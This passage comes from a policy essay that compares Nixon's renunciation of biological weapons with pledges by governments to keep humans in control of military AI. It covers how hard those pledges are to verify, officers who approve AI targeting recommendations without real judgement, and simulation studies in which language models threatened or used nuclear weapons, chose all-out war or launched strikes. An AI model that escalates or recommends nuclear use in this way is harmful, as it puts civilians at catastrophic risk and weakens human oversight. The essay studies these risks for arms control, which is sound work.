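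They would probably have found that money easier to get if Fort Detrick had still been making weapons. Leitenberg testified that virtually every line of research in the Soviet programme after 1972 followed something visible in the American programme before 1969. If American weapons scientists had taken up genetic engineering in the 1970s, they would have given Soviet scientists more to copy, and news of the work would probably have leaked. The US government tried to reclassify many of its old weapons documents in 2001, but some reports had by then been circulating fairly freely for more than 35 years, according to a passage from Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the Federation of American Scientists quotes. General Smirnov's critics would also have had no American renunciation to use against him.

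Meselson gave PBS another reason to think that a continuing American programme would have driven the Soviet one forward. In a 1992 declaration, Moscow said that Soviet officials had known in 1969 that the Americans were far ahead. They apparently decided then to build factories that could make the weapons on demand. One theory he mentioned, without endorsing it, was that they thought the renunciation was a trick to keep them behind. If they wanted to catch up, further American progress would have made them more anxious to do so. The declaration is not strong evidence, since the CISSM lecture calls part of it a "débâcle".

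The United States could also have kept its biological weapons to bargain with. It did this with chemical weapons and eventually got a treaty with inspections. The negotiations for that treaty led the Politburo to plan the destruction of its biological stockpile in 1986, because it feared foreign visitors. This is the best argument that Nixon gave something away for nothing. But the chemical treaty was not ready until 1993, and according to the lecture, Russia had still not destroyed "one gram" of its chemical weapons by April 2001. Western governments also thought a biological ban was largely unverifiable. If the United States had insisted on inspections, it might have kept making biological weapons for decades while it waited, and used genetic engineering to improve them.

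A continuing American programme therefore seems more likely to have sped up the Soviet one than slowed it. It might have slowed it if Soviet leaders wanted the weapons only as long as nobody else had them, and no available document rules that out. Even so, the United States gave up a weapon it hardly needed and got a useful treaty. That was a good decision despite the Soviet cheating, and would have been even if no other country had followed its example.

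### What a rival can believe

When restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does, the rival has a reason to believe in it. Ben cannot see over the wall into Ana's garden, but if he knows that she doesn't care about her lawn and pays a lot for water, he can believe that she has stopped watering it. A promise like the one in the second example, where C = 6, is harder to believe, because Ben knows that Ana will start watering again if she becomes more than one-third sure that he is cheating. He therefore has to consider what she suspects as well as what she wants.

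Ben must also judge Ana's interest as she does. If he loves his own lawn, he may be unable to imagine anyone letting the grass die. General Smirnov had faith in biological weapons. If he put their value to the Americans closer to 10 than to 1, he would have found it hard to believe that Nixon had given them up. His critics in the Defence Ministry could have believed Nixon much more easily.

Nixon's public explanation, that the weapons were unpredictable and hard to control, cannot have helped convince the Soviet Union that the renunciation was real. According to the CISSM lecture, the Soviet Union had known of American field tests since 1949, including the large Pacific trials of the 1960s. Meselson was less sure that it knew about the Pacific trials, but he told PBS that published accounts called them very successful. A Soviet analyst who knew how the trials had gone would have seen that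 Nixon's explanation was partly false, and might then have doubted the renunciation.

Meselson's argument about cheap weapons would have been more convincing, and Soviet leaders, who also had nuclear weapons, could have followed it. But if Nixon had made it in public, he would also have told poorer governments that biological weapons worked. He could have made it to Soviet leaders in private, though it might have leaked.

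## What governments have promised about human control of military AI

When Nixon renounced toxins in 1970, he ruled out making them by any method, so it was clear what the Army had to stop doing. A human-control pledge covers a military decision, to which several people and machines usually contribute. In a nuclear alert, for example, satellites and radars pick up what may be a missile, and software sorts the signals. Officers judge whether the attack is real, advisers propose responses, a head of government chooses one, and crews carry out the order. Governments have promised most clearly to keep a person in charge of choosing the response. Only some of their promises cover the earlier steps, where faulty software could make a leader believe missiles were coming when none were.

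### Nuclear weapons

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. France and Britain have a similar policy. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution on nuclear command, takes note of their promise of human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions".

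"Informing" is the most important word in the promise because it covers work such as an officer's judgement of whether a radar signal is an attack, which informs the leader's decision. A government that left this judgement to software would be breaking its word. But the promise covers only critical actions, and each government decides for itself which those are. Governments might disagree, for example, about whether to count a program that chooses which satellite images an analyst sees first.

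Like Nixon, all three governments made their promises as national policy, without a treaty and without conditions on what rivals did. The United States did urge others to follow. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly called on China and Russia to make the same declaration. But France and Britain described their promises as long-standing policy, so unlike Nixon they were not announcing that they would stop doing anything. A new American administration can also replace its predecessor's posture review.

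President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China reached a narrower understanding in Peru on 16 November 2024. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes them as agreeing on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Diyalog Gazetesi's *Tarihi adım*, a Turkish newspaper report, China's foreign ministry issued a text similar to the American one. The understanding covers only the final decision. Xi would still be keeping to it if software detected incoming American missiles and recommended a nuclear response, as long as he gave the order himself.

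India has also stated the principle without extending it to AI advice. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India's delegate, Manish Tewari, told a General Assembly committee on 19 October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". He acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions".

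### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The broadest and vaguest promise came out of President Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it to CNBC the next day, and *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes him. He said humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

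These versions cover different decisions. If people must be involved in any military decision, the promise covers each air strike, but if they must be involved only when a major operation is launched, a general could approve a campaign and leave the software to pick its targets. Bessent did not define "major". He also did not say what a person must do to be involved, so an officer who approves whatever the software recommends might count as involved. His phrase "military decisions that SI makes" seems to allow for that.

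It is also unclear whether Xi would describe the agreement the same way. The two governments did not put it in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump they should "ensure that AI remains under human control", words that do not mention military decisions. An unwritten promise that only one side has described in detail is a poor basis for later complaints, because the other side can say it agreed to something else.

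### Weapons, and military AI in general

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is an internal order, the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, though people often read it that way. The directive allows autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Most need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, but the Deputy Secretary can waive that review when the military need is urgent.

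The directive covers weapons, so software that only recommends targets to an officer largely falls outside it. The department can also rewrite its own directive, while a law would be harder to change. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress has passed neither, according to the Epoch Times article *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026).

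Governments have gone further on AI that advises commanders, though in declarations that are not legally binding. In November 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 governments had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. It covers software that helps commanders decide, as well as weapons. The endorsing governments promise to use AI within a responsible human chain of command and to train people against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's answer too readily. An earlier American draft also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the final version left that out.

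The nuclear promise appeared again in September 2024, in a text that about 60 governments endorsed at a conference in Seoul on responsible military AI. This text included human control of the actions that inform a nuclear decision. China did not endorse it, but two months later Xi agreed with Biden on the narrower wording, which leaves those actions out. China may have objected to the broader wording or to some other part of the Seoul text.

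| Pledge | Decision covered | Who made it | Conditions stated | Does it reach advice and planning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear policy, 2022 | Starting or stopping nuclear use | Biden administration | None | Yes, if "critical" |
| French and British nuclear policy | Nuclear use | Both governments | None | Yes, if "critical" |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Nuclear use | Two leaders | None | No |
| India, 2026 | Nuclear use | Indian government | None | No |
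| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it | "Major" military actions | Two leaders, unwritten | None | Unclear |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Use of force by autonomous weapons | US Defense Department | Officials can waive the review in urgent need | Mostly no |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Military AI in general | Endorsing governments, not in law | None | Yes |

None of these pledges gives foreign governments a way to check whether it is being kept, so the table has no column for checking. The reviews under Directive 3000.09 come closest to an inspection, but American officials carry them out on American weapons.

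On 21 November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to work towards an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but left open whether it would be binding. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block any proposal.

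### How the nuclear powers voted

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted for the first time on AI in nuclear command. Mexico had proposed the resolution, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command systems, including those containing AI. It urged nuclear states to publish policies stating that these systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons. It also asked them to report to other governments on how they were carrying out those policies, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

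The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those against. These are six of the nine countries known or believed to have nuclear weapons, and three of them had promised much of what the resolution asked for. The other three nuclear-armed countries, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it.

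The same day, the Assembly passed a second resolution, on military AI in general, by 167 votes to 5. The United States objected to it, and American diplomats said that it risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, treats the American vote on nuclear command as part of the same outlook. The objection was new, since the United States had voted for a similar general text in 2024, when only Russia and North Korea opposed it in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

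Britain and France must have had a different reason, one specific to the nuclear resolution, because neither voted against the general resolution or abstained on it. The Assembly had demanded human control over whole command systems, whereas their own policy covers only critical actions. It had also called the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which governments that rely on the weapons seldom like to endorse. Either could explain their votes, and so could a dislike of taking instructions on the subject from countries without nuclear weapons. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from India's Observer Research Foundation, lists this divide among the resolution's limits, along with rivalry between the powers and their uneven commitments.

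The votes are weak evidence of what these governments do. A government that plans to hand decisions to machines would vote the same way as one that keeps people in command but refuses to let the Assembly define its duty.

### Russia

The Assembly noted promises by the United States, China, France and Britain, but none by Russia, which has more nuclear weapons than any country except perhaps the United States. It urged the nuclear states that had not published such a policy to publish one.

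Russia's conduct elsewhere suggests that it wants few international rules on military AI. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records that Russia voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, saying that the text would undermine the expert talks in Geneva. Russia's later conduct at those talks weakens this defence. In November 2026, its procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings, according to The News International. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) also covers the dispute.

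That month Russia also won a United Nations committee vote for its own resolution on AI, by 79 to 57 with 42 abstentions. The resolution called for wider access to the technology and warned against a monopoly by a few companies and states. *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (CNews, 2026) reports that its drafters expressly excluded military uses.

President Putin had a chance to join a pledge in Shenzhen, where he met Trump and Xi on 19 November. The three leaders declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists their other agreements, which cover United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of officials from international courts, but not AI. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according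 to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, which at least gave the American and British ambassadors grounds to complain about its hidden programme. Without a Russian pledge on AI in nuclear command, foreign governments would lack even those grounds if they learned that Russia had automated part of its command system.

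### What armed forces already do with AI

War on the Rocks lists the military uses of AI as gathering and analysing intelligence, supporting decisions, recommending targets, command and control, and steering weapons. It reports that such tools have been used in recent wars in the Middle East and Ukraine. The pledges are weakest in the stages before the final order, where most of these uses fall.

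In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. She said people checked its output. Central Command had also tried a program that proposed weapons and plans of attack, but she said it often did worse than human planners. AI has improved a great deal since then, so her remark is a poor guide to what such a program could do now.

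In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts used the system only to cross-check information. If the officer was right, a person approved each strike but had so little time to judge it that the army had in effect delegated much of the decision to the system.

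Much less is public about nuclear command. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve the command's decision-making but must never make the decisions. His statement fits the American policy of 2022 and shows that the command intended to use AI for advice.

The American and Chinese armed forces both want more of this technology. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, as Frudd reports. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions and act before its enemies can. He supports the Shenzhen understanding, but thinks that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

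### The American and Chinese talks

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, which China's foreign ministry confirmed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. When they met again in Washington in September, the American government announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese account added that AI "must be kept under human control". Neither account mentions military command in the passages quoted by War on the Rocks. The arrangement includes no means of enforcement or verification.

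Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The rest of his remarks concerned civilian models and incidents, though he may have been referring to military command here. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also expected the channel to deal with events such as an AI agent breaking into foreign websites or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. One of them, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, mentioned nuclear command only as a case in which a warning should quickly reach both leaders.

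The dialogue has therefore not publicly addressed military command. Trump and Xi discussed the subject themselves in Shenzhen, but neither government has published instructions for its negotiators to make the leaders' understanding more precise.

It is even harder to find out whether either government believes the other. Reports on the Shenzhen understanding by Reuters, VOA and Bloomberg (carried by Mint as *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*) quote nobody on whether the other side will keep its word. Bessent said only that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview he called Chinese AI models dangerous.

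The nearest evidence concerns Chinese suspicion of American motives in general. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". In the same article, four people who attended the first official talks, in Switzerland in 2024, recalled that the talks had gone badly. The Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and complained about export controls instead. Xi nonetheless accepted the nuclear understanding that November. He may have trusted Biden more than his delegates did, or he may have agreed because he didn't want a machine to launch China's missiles anyway and so gave up nothing.

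## Where the comparison with military AI holds and where it fails

Rivals cannot verify a government's promise to keep people in command of its military, just as they could not verify Nixon's renunciation in 1969. But Nixon gave up weapons that filled a factory and that his generals hardly wanted. A government that keeps AI out of command gives up only one use of machines it will still own, and its generals may want that use very much.

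### What an outsider could see

When the United States stopped making biological weapons, it had stocks to destroy and buildings to convert, and it could show foreigners both. This proof was partial, but a Soviet planner who believed it could also expect some warning if the Americans decided to resume production, because they would first have to rebuild plants and rehire specialists.

Delegating military decisions to AI leaves far less for inspectors to see than a biological weapons programme does. A command post that stopped delegating would still have the same computers, screens and officers. An administrator could change a setting so that strikes went ahead unless an officer objected, and change it back before inspectors arrived. Even if inspectors saw the true setting, it could be changed within minutes of their visit.

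Arms inspectors have usually relied on physical measurements that experts can repeat and check against objective standards, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes. Nobody has a comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. Some researchers study a model's internal parts to work out what it is computing, but according to the paper, their methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Better methods would help only a little to verify a pledge of human control, because they would describe the software, while the pledge concerns what an officer does with its output.

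If a country's air defences always respond to a new kind of threat within a second, its rivals can conclude that nobody stopped to think about each shot. Rivals could learn something from response times in exercises or small clashes, but nothing about a decision to launch nuclear weapons, which they hope never to see.

The ease of changing software also helps the side that holds back. General Wheeler worried in 1969 that a country that closed its weapons plants could not quickly reopen them if it found its rival cheating. A government that keeps people in command can continue testing the software and training officers to use it, and could hand decisions over to it fairly quickly if necessary. It therefore risks less by trusting a rival than Nixon did, though being able to reverse course so easily also makes its own promise less reassuring to the rival.

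### Advice that nobody refuses

Pledges of human control leave room for AI advice, much as Nixon's directive left room for defensive research into methods of attack. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The seven include Russia, although the General Assembly's 2025 resolution noted no such Russian promise. The paper adds that AI may still shape the assessments and options that reach the people who decide.

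A government can begin developing biological weapons, or hand military decisions to AI, gradually and without anyone ordering it. The American biological programme moved from protection to weapons in this way during the Second World War. Similarly, a commander may begin by checking every recommendation from an AI system, find that nearly all are good, and check fewer each month.

Approval figures will not reliably show when this has happened. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets and 950 of them are sound. An officer with excellent judgement approves 950, while one who approves everything approves 1,000. If the system improves until 990 are sound, the first officer approves 990 and the second still approves 1,000. As the advice improves, it becomes harder to tell from these figures whether an officer is judging each target or approving out of habit.

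An army could test whether its officers check an AI's recommendations by including some it knows to be wrong in exercises and counting how many the officers reject. Nobody could test the intentions of a scientist working with anthrax so directly. But officers who suspect they are in an exercise will be more careful than usual, and a foreign government would still have to take the army's word for the results.

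### Orders, accidents and defectors

Nixon could not fully control his own agencies, as the CIA's hidden toxins showed. A president who promises to keep humans in command depends on many more people than Nixon did, including officers at every command post and the contractors who update their software. Many of them could break the promise without meaning to, whereas the CIA officials who kept the toxins had an order to destroy them. An officer who approves strikes faster and faster may believe he is still making the decisions when he no longer is.

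Military software can record each recommendation it makes, how long an officer looked at it and what he did. A president who insisted on such records, and had someone independent read them, could know more about his own forces than Nixon knew about the CIA. The records would reassure a rival less, because the rival could suspect that someone had edited them. An army would also hesitate to share them because they would reveal how it fights.

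An agency might also undercut the pledge on purpose. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people then have less chance to hold back. If so, an intelligence service might be tempted to hint that its country's retaliation is automatic while its president promises to keep humans in command. The FBI's false reports to Moscow after 1969 undercut Nixon's pledge in much the same way.

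An accident with military AI would probably reveal less than the one at Sverdlovsk did. Investigators there could trace the deaths to a laboratory by working out where the victims had been. If an army bombs the wrong house on a machine's advice, the ruins look the same as they would after a human mistake. Survivors can show that something went wrong, but investigators need the army's records or an officer who will talk to learn who or what made the decision.

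Officers may tell outsiders how they use military AI sooner than Soviet scientists revealed the weapons programme. Few people at the Soviet institutes had clearance to know that their work was for offensive weapons, but anyone who approves strikes knows roughly how long he spends on each. Israeli officers described the Lavender targeting system to reporters during the war in which they used it.

But an officer's evidence is easier to dispute than Pasechnik's. Pasechnik had directed an institute whose main work had no lawful purpose, whereas an officer who approves a strike in 20 seconds works in a lawful command post. The officer's government can call him careless, or deny his account of the system, as the Israeli army did.

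*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, discusses asylum for people who report violations. It cites two American precedents. A 1949 law let the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with weapons expertise. The draft is about developing very powerful AI, but states could offer the same protection to officers who report violations of a human-control pledge. This would be easy to add to the pledge and probably more useful than a tour of a command centre.

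### How much delegation is worth

The two cases differ most in military value. The American armed services hardly wanted biological weapons, but they do want the speed of AI. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, write that states are unlikely to limit their own capabilities without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same. They cite a French defence ethics committee, which in 2021 advised continuing research into autonomous weapons partly because an enemy might build them. Nixon renounced biological weapons without such a guarantee, but they were of little use to him.

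In the payoff formula, restraint is worthwhile when C, the amount a state saves by it, is greater than the average value of what the state gives up. When a state refrains from delegating command to machines, most of the saving comes from avoiding disastrous mistakes. Because people make such mistakes too, only the extra risk from the machine counts toward C.

Some invented figures show how much depends on that risk. Suppose faster decisions are worth 8 to a state that delegates if its rival has also delegated and 3 if it has not, and a disastrous mistake means a loss of 100. If p is the chance that the rival has delegated, faster decisions are worth 8p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 5p, on average.

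| Extra chance of a disastrous mistake | Saving from restraint (C) | When restraint pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 | Always |
| 5 per cent | 5 | If p is below 40 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 2 | Never |

With the least reliable system, the state is in the position Nixon thought he was in and can keep people in command without knowing what its rival does, whereas with the middle system it has to guess what its rival is doing. If engineers keep improving the software, the state could move from the top row to the bottom within a few years, even if its rival does nothing differently. The Army's historians had feared that genetic engineering might cause the same shift with biological weapons.

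For nuclear weapons the mistake is far worse. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 100, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does, unless the extra risk of a mistake is below 0.08 per cent, or 1 in 1,250. No government has been through enough nuclear crises to show that a machine is that safe. The advantage of speed may also be small for a country with missile submarines at sea, since it can wait and still retaliate. A country that fears losing all its missiles in a first strike would value speed more.

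These figures assume that speed is worth more against a fast rival. If speed is instead worth most against a rival that still waits for people to decide, a believable pledge by one side to keep humans in command would tempt the other to delegate decisions to machines. Proof that the United States had sincerely given up biological weapons would likewise have tempted a Soviet leader who wanted a monopoly on them.

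### What the simulations measured

Researchers have begun to test how AI models behave in imaginary nuclear crises. The results are the best public evidence on the risk of mistakes, but they measure it only indirectly. Most of the models are large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, and none of the tests used a system that an army had built for command.

Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model that the change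 was an accident.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level of using tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons or a higher level. That figure may overstate how often a model fired a weapon, because the higher levels include threats of a larger attack. Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice. Payne writes in his main text that the accident rule pushed it there from lesser nuclear options, but in some footnotes he writes that it chose all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing badly.

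GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it was cautious, its opponents learned to exploit this, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it used or threatened nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. The number of games is small, and the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. But real crises often have deadlines, and a general who had tested the model only in exercises without them would have thought it safe.

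Payne's cautious model was restrained in its use of force. Its example may suggest that believable restraint invites attack, but a human-control pledge does not promise that kind of restraint. A president can keep every decision in human hands and still threaten to retaliate.

Jensen and colleagues used a simpler and much larger test. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models from American and Chinese developers advised a named country by choosing from a short list of actions. The researchers varied the country and the wording, shuffled the options and asked every version five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

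In the crises, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. When asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions, and for 24 per cent it switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options.

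The researchers had set the models to allow some random variation. An army could reduce that variation to get more consistent answers, but they would not necessarily be better. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in the crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. In otherwise identical situations, they chose a nuclear option on average in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because the two countries have different forces and doctrines and might reasonably act differently.

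In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single move in a board game. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, and a launch was certain to win. Touchent told each model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention deaths. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to do all its analysis in English raised the English figure to 93 per cent. Five other models launched in most runs in every language.

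All three studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version of Touchent's game, reached the level of tactical nuclear use in only 17 per cent of Payne's games without a deadline, and chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers in the crises that Jensen and colleagues described. The tests are too different for anyone to average these figures, but the figures show that a model's restraint in one setting is weak evidence of how it will behave in another, and an officer in a war would be using it in a setting that nobody had tested.

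None of the three studies had people face the same choices, so none measures how much riskier a model is than a general, which is the figure the formula needs. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier war game about the United States and China, by Lamparth and others, in which the models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national security experts, but that game had no nuclear options. The three studies also do not show what a commander would do with a model's advice, or what he would gain from getting it quickly. They are a good reason not to let today's models decide on nuclear use. We can infer much less from them about a program that picks out incoming missiles for a ship's crew, and some of their findings may not apply to later models.

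### What writers on AI treaties took from the Convention

Work on AI treaties usually cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes it as lacking formal verification and "notoriously violated". In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues compare it with four other arrangements covering nuclear energy, nuclear missiles, chemical weapons and exports. They conclude that the Convention failed to detect the Soviet programme because it relied on states to report on themselves, and that verification is essential for agreements on AI.

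That is a fair account of why the Soviet programme stayed hidden, but the paper's other cases complicate the lesson. International inspectors were already working under the nuclear treaty when Iran began its secret programme. According to the paper, an exiled opposition group exposed that programme in 2002. The inspectors then confirmed the violation. Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining a treaty with inspections, and Russia protected it in the Security Council. Inspectors can confirm a reported violation, but other governments still have to act on the evidence.

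Wasil and colleagues attribute the American rejection of the 2001 protocol to concern for commercial secrets in one place and to doubts that it would detect cheating in another. Both were among the American reasons, but they call for different remedies for AI. Engineers might address concern about secrets by designing checks that reveal less, while a government that thinks the checks are too weak will want inspectors to see more.

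The paper's summary of the Soviet programme repeats the disputed claim about intercontinental missiles. A larger problem is that it treats the episode only as a treaty failure. Nixon gave up the weapons more than two years before anyone signed the treaty, for reasons that did not depend on Soviet honesty. His decision is evidence that restraint sometimes does not require verification, but anyone who starts with the treaty will conclude that it does.

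In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) is more hopeful because he studied nuclear treaties. The strongest inspection systems have had no known major failures, though they have faced few known attempts at serious cheating. Weaker, earlier systems repeatedly missed secret sites, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the inspections. Baker therefore recommends starting with a limited system for AI and leaving room to extend it.

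Meselson feared that a weak protocol would show how easily a government could cheat. The history of biological weapons partly supports his caution, since the exposure of Biopreparat led to years of negotiation but no inspectorate. Baker's plan depends on governments reacting to a failure by asking for more inspections, as they did after Iraq, rather than concluding that inspections are useless.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looks at how such agreements end. The Convention has no time limit, but a party can withdraw on three months' notice if it explains to the Security Council the extraordinary events that forced it to leave. No party has ever withdrawn, but that doesn't show that every party complied, because the Soviet government had no need to leave a treaty it was secretly breaking. The United States, by contrast, withdrew openly from the Anti-Ballistic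 Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted missile defences the treaty forbade, so Russia at least knew that the limits no longer applied.

Finke recommends four months' notice for a treaty limiting the computing power that developers use to train AI. He chose this partly because the fastest construction of a large data centre so far took about four months, so the other parties would have time to respond. A government can hand command decisions to AI much faster than it can build a data centre, and three or four months' notice would not protect other states from one that had already prepared the software. A duty to announce the change could still be useful because a government that announced it would have to defend it in public, but a government planning to cheat would not announce it.

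### Chips, training and command practice

Most proposed checks on AI apply to its development. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find and count than software. Baker suggests building mechanisms into the chips that would let inspectors confirm how an owner had used the chips without seeing the owner's secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that forms of access such as physical inspections of data centres can often replace them.

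These checks could show that a country had trained a model larger than a treaty allowed, but they would show little about who makes decisions in its armed forces. An army could run a permitted model on computers in a bunker that no inspector would enter. Even a complete record of its calculations would show only that the model had recommended a strike, not whether the officer who approved the strike had thought about it.

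Baker comes closest to the subject with an example of a rule that states might want, requiring developers to train models for autonomous weapons in ways that reduce unintended behaviour. Inspectors might be able to check compliance, and the rule could make accidents less likely. But an army could comply and still let such a model choose all its targets.

Measures aimed at armies' habits would be more relevant. Shoker and colleagues, reporting on a workshop that OpenAI helped to organise, recommend hotlines, sharing incident reports and joint tabletop exercises, and mention the Cold War practice of inviting foreign observers to military exercises. Observers at a command exercise could time the officers' decisions, see what information they had besides the machine's advice, and watch how they handled a wrong recommendation. The host could stage all this, as the Soviet institutes staged civilian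 work, and could behave differently in a war. Still, observers who came every year and could choose the unit would be harder to fool, and officers who had practised refusing bad advice might be more likely to refuse it in a war.

### Pledges the precedent supports, and pledges it does not

The American experience gives most support to a unilateral, unconditional promise to leave the use of nuclear weapons to people. A mistaken launch would be so disastrous for the country that made it that the promise is worth keeping even if a rival automates its own forces. The best objection is Gray's, that governments give up only what they hardly want. No president is eager to let a machine start a nuclear war, so the promise may change nothing. But it could still make it harder for a contractor or an ambitious officer to win support within the government for an automatic system, as Nixon's decision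 probably made it harder for scientists elsewhere to win support for a weapons programme.

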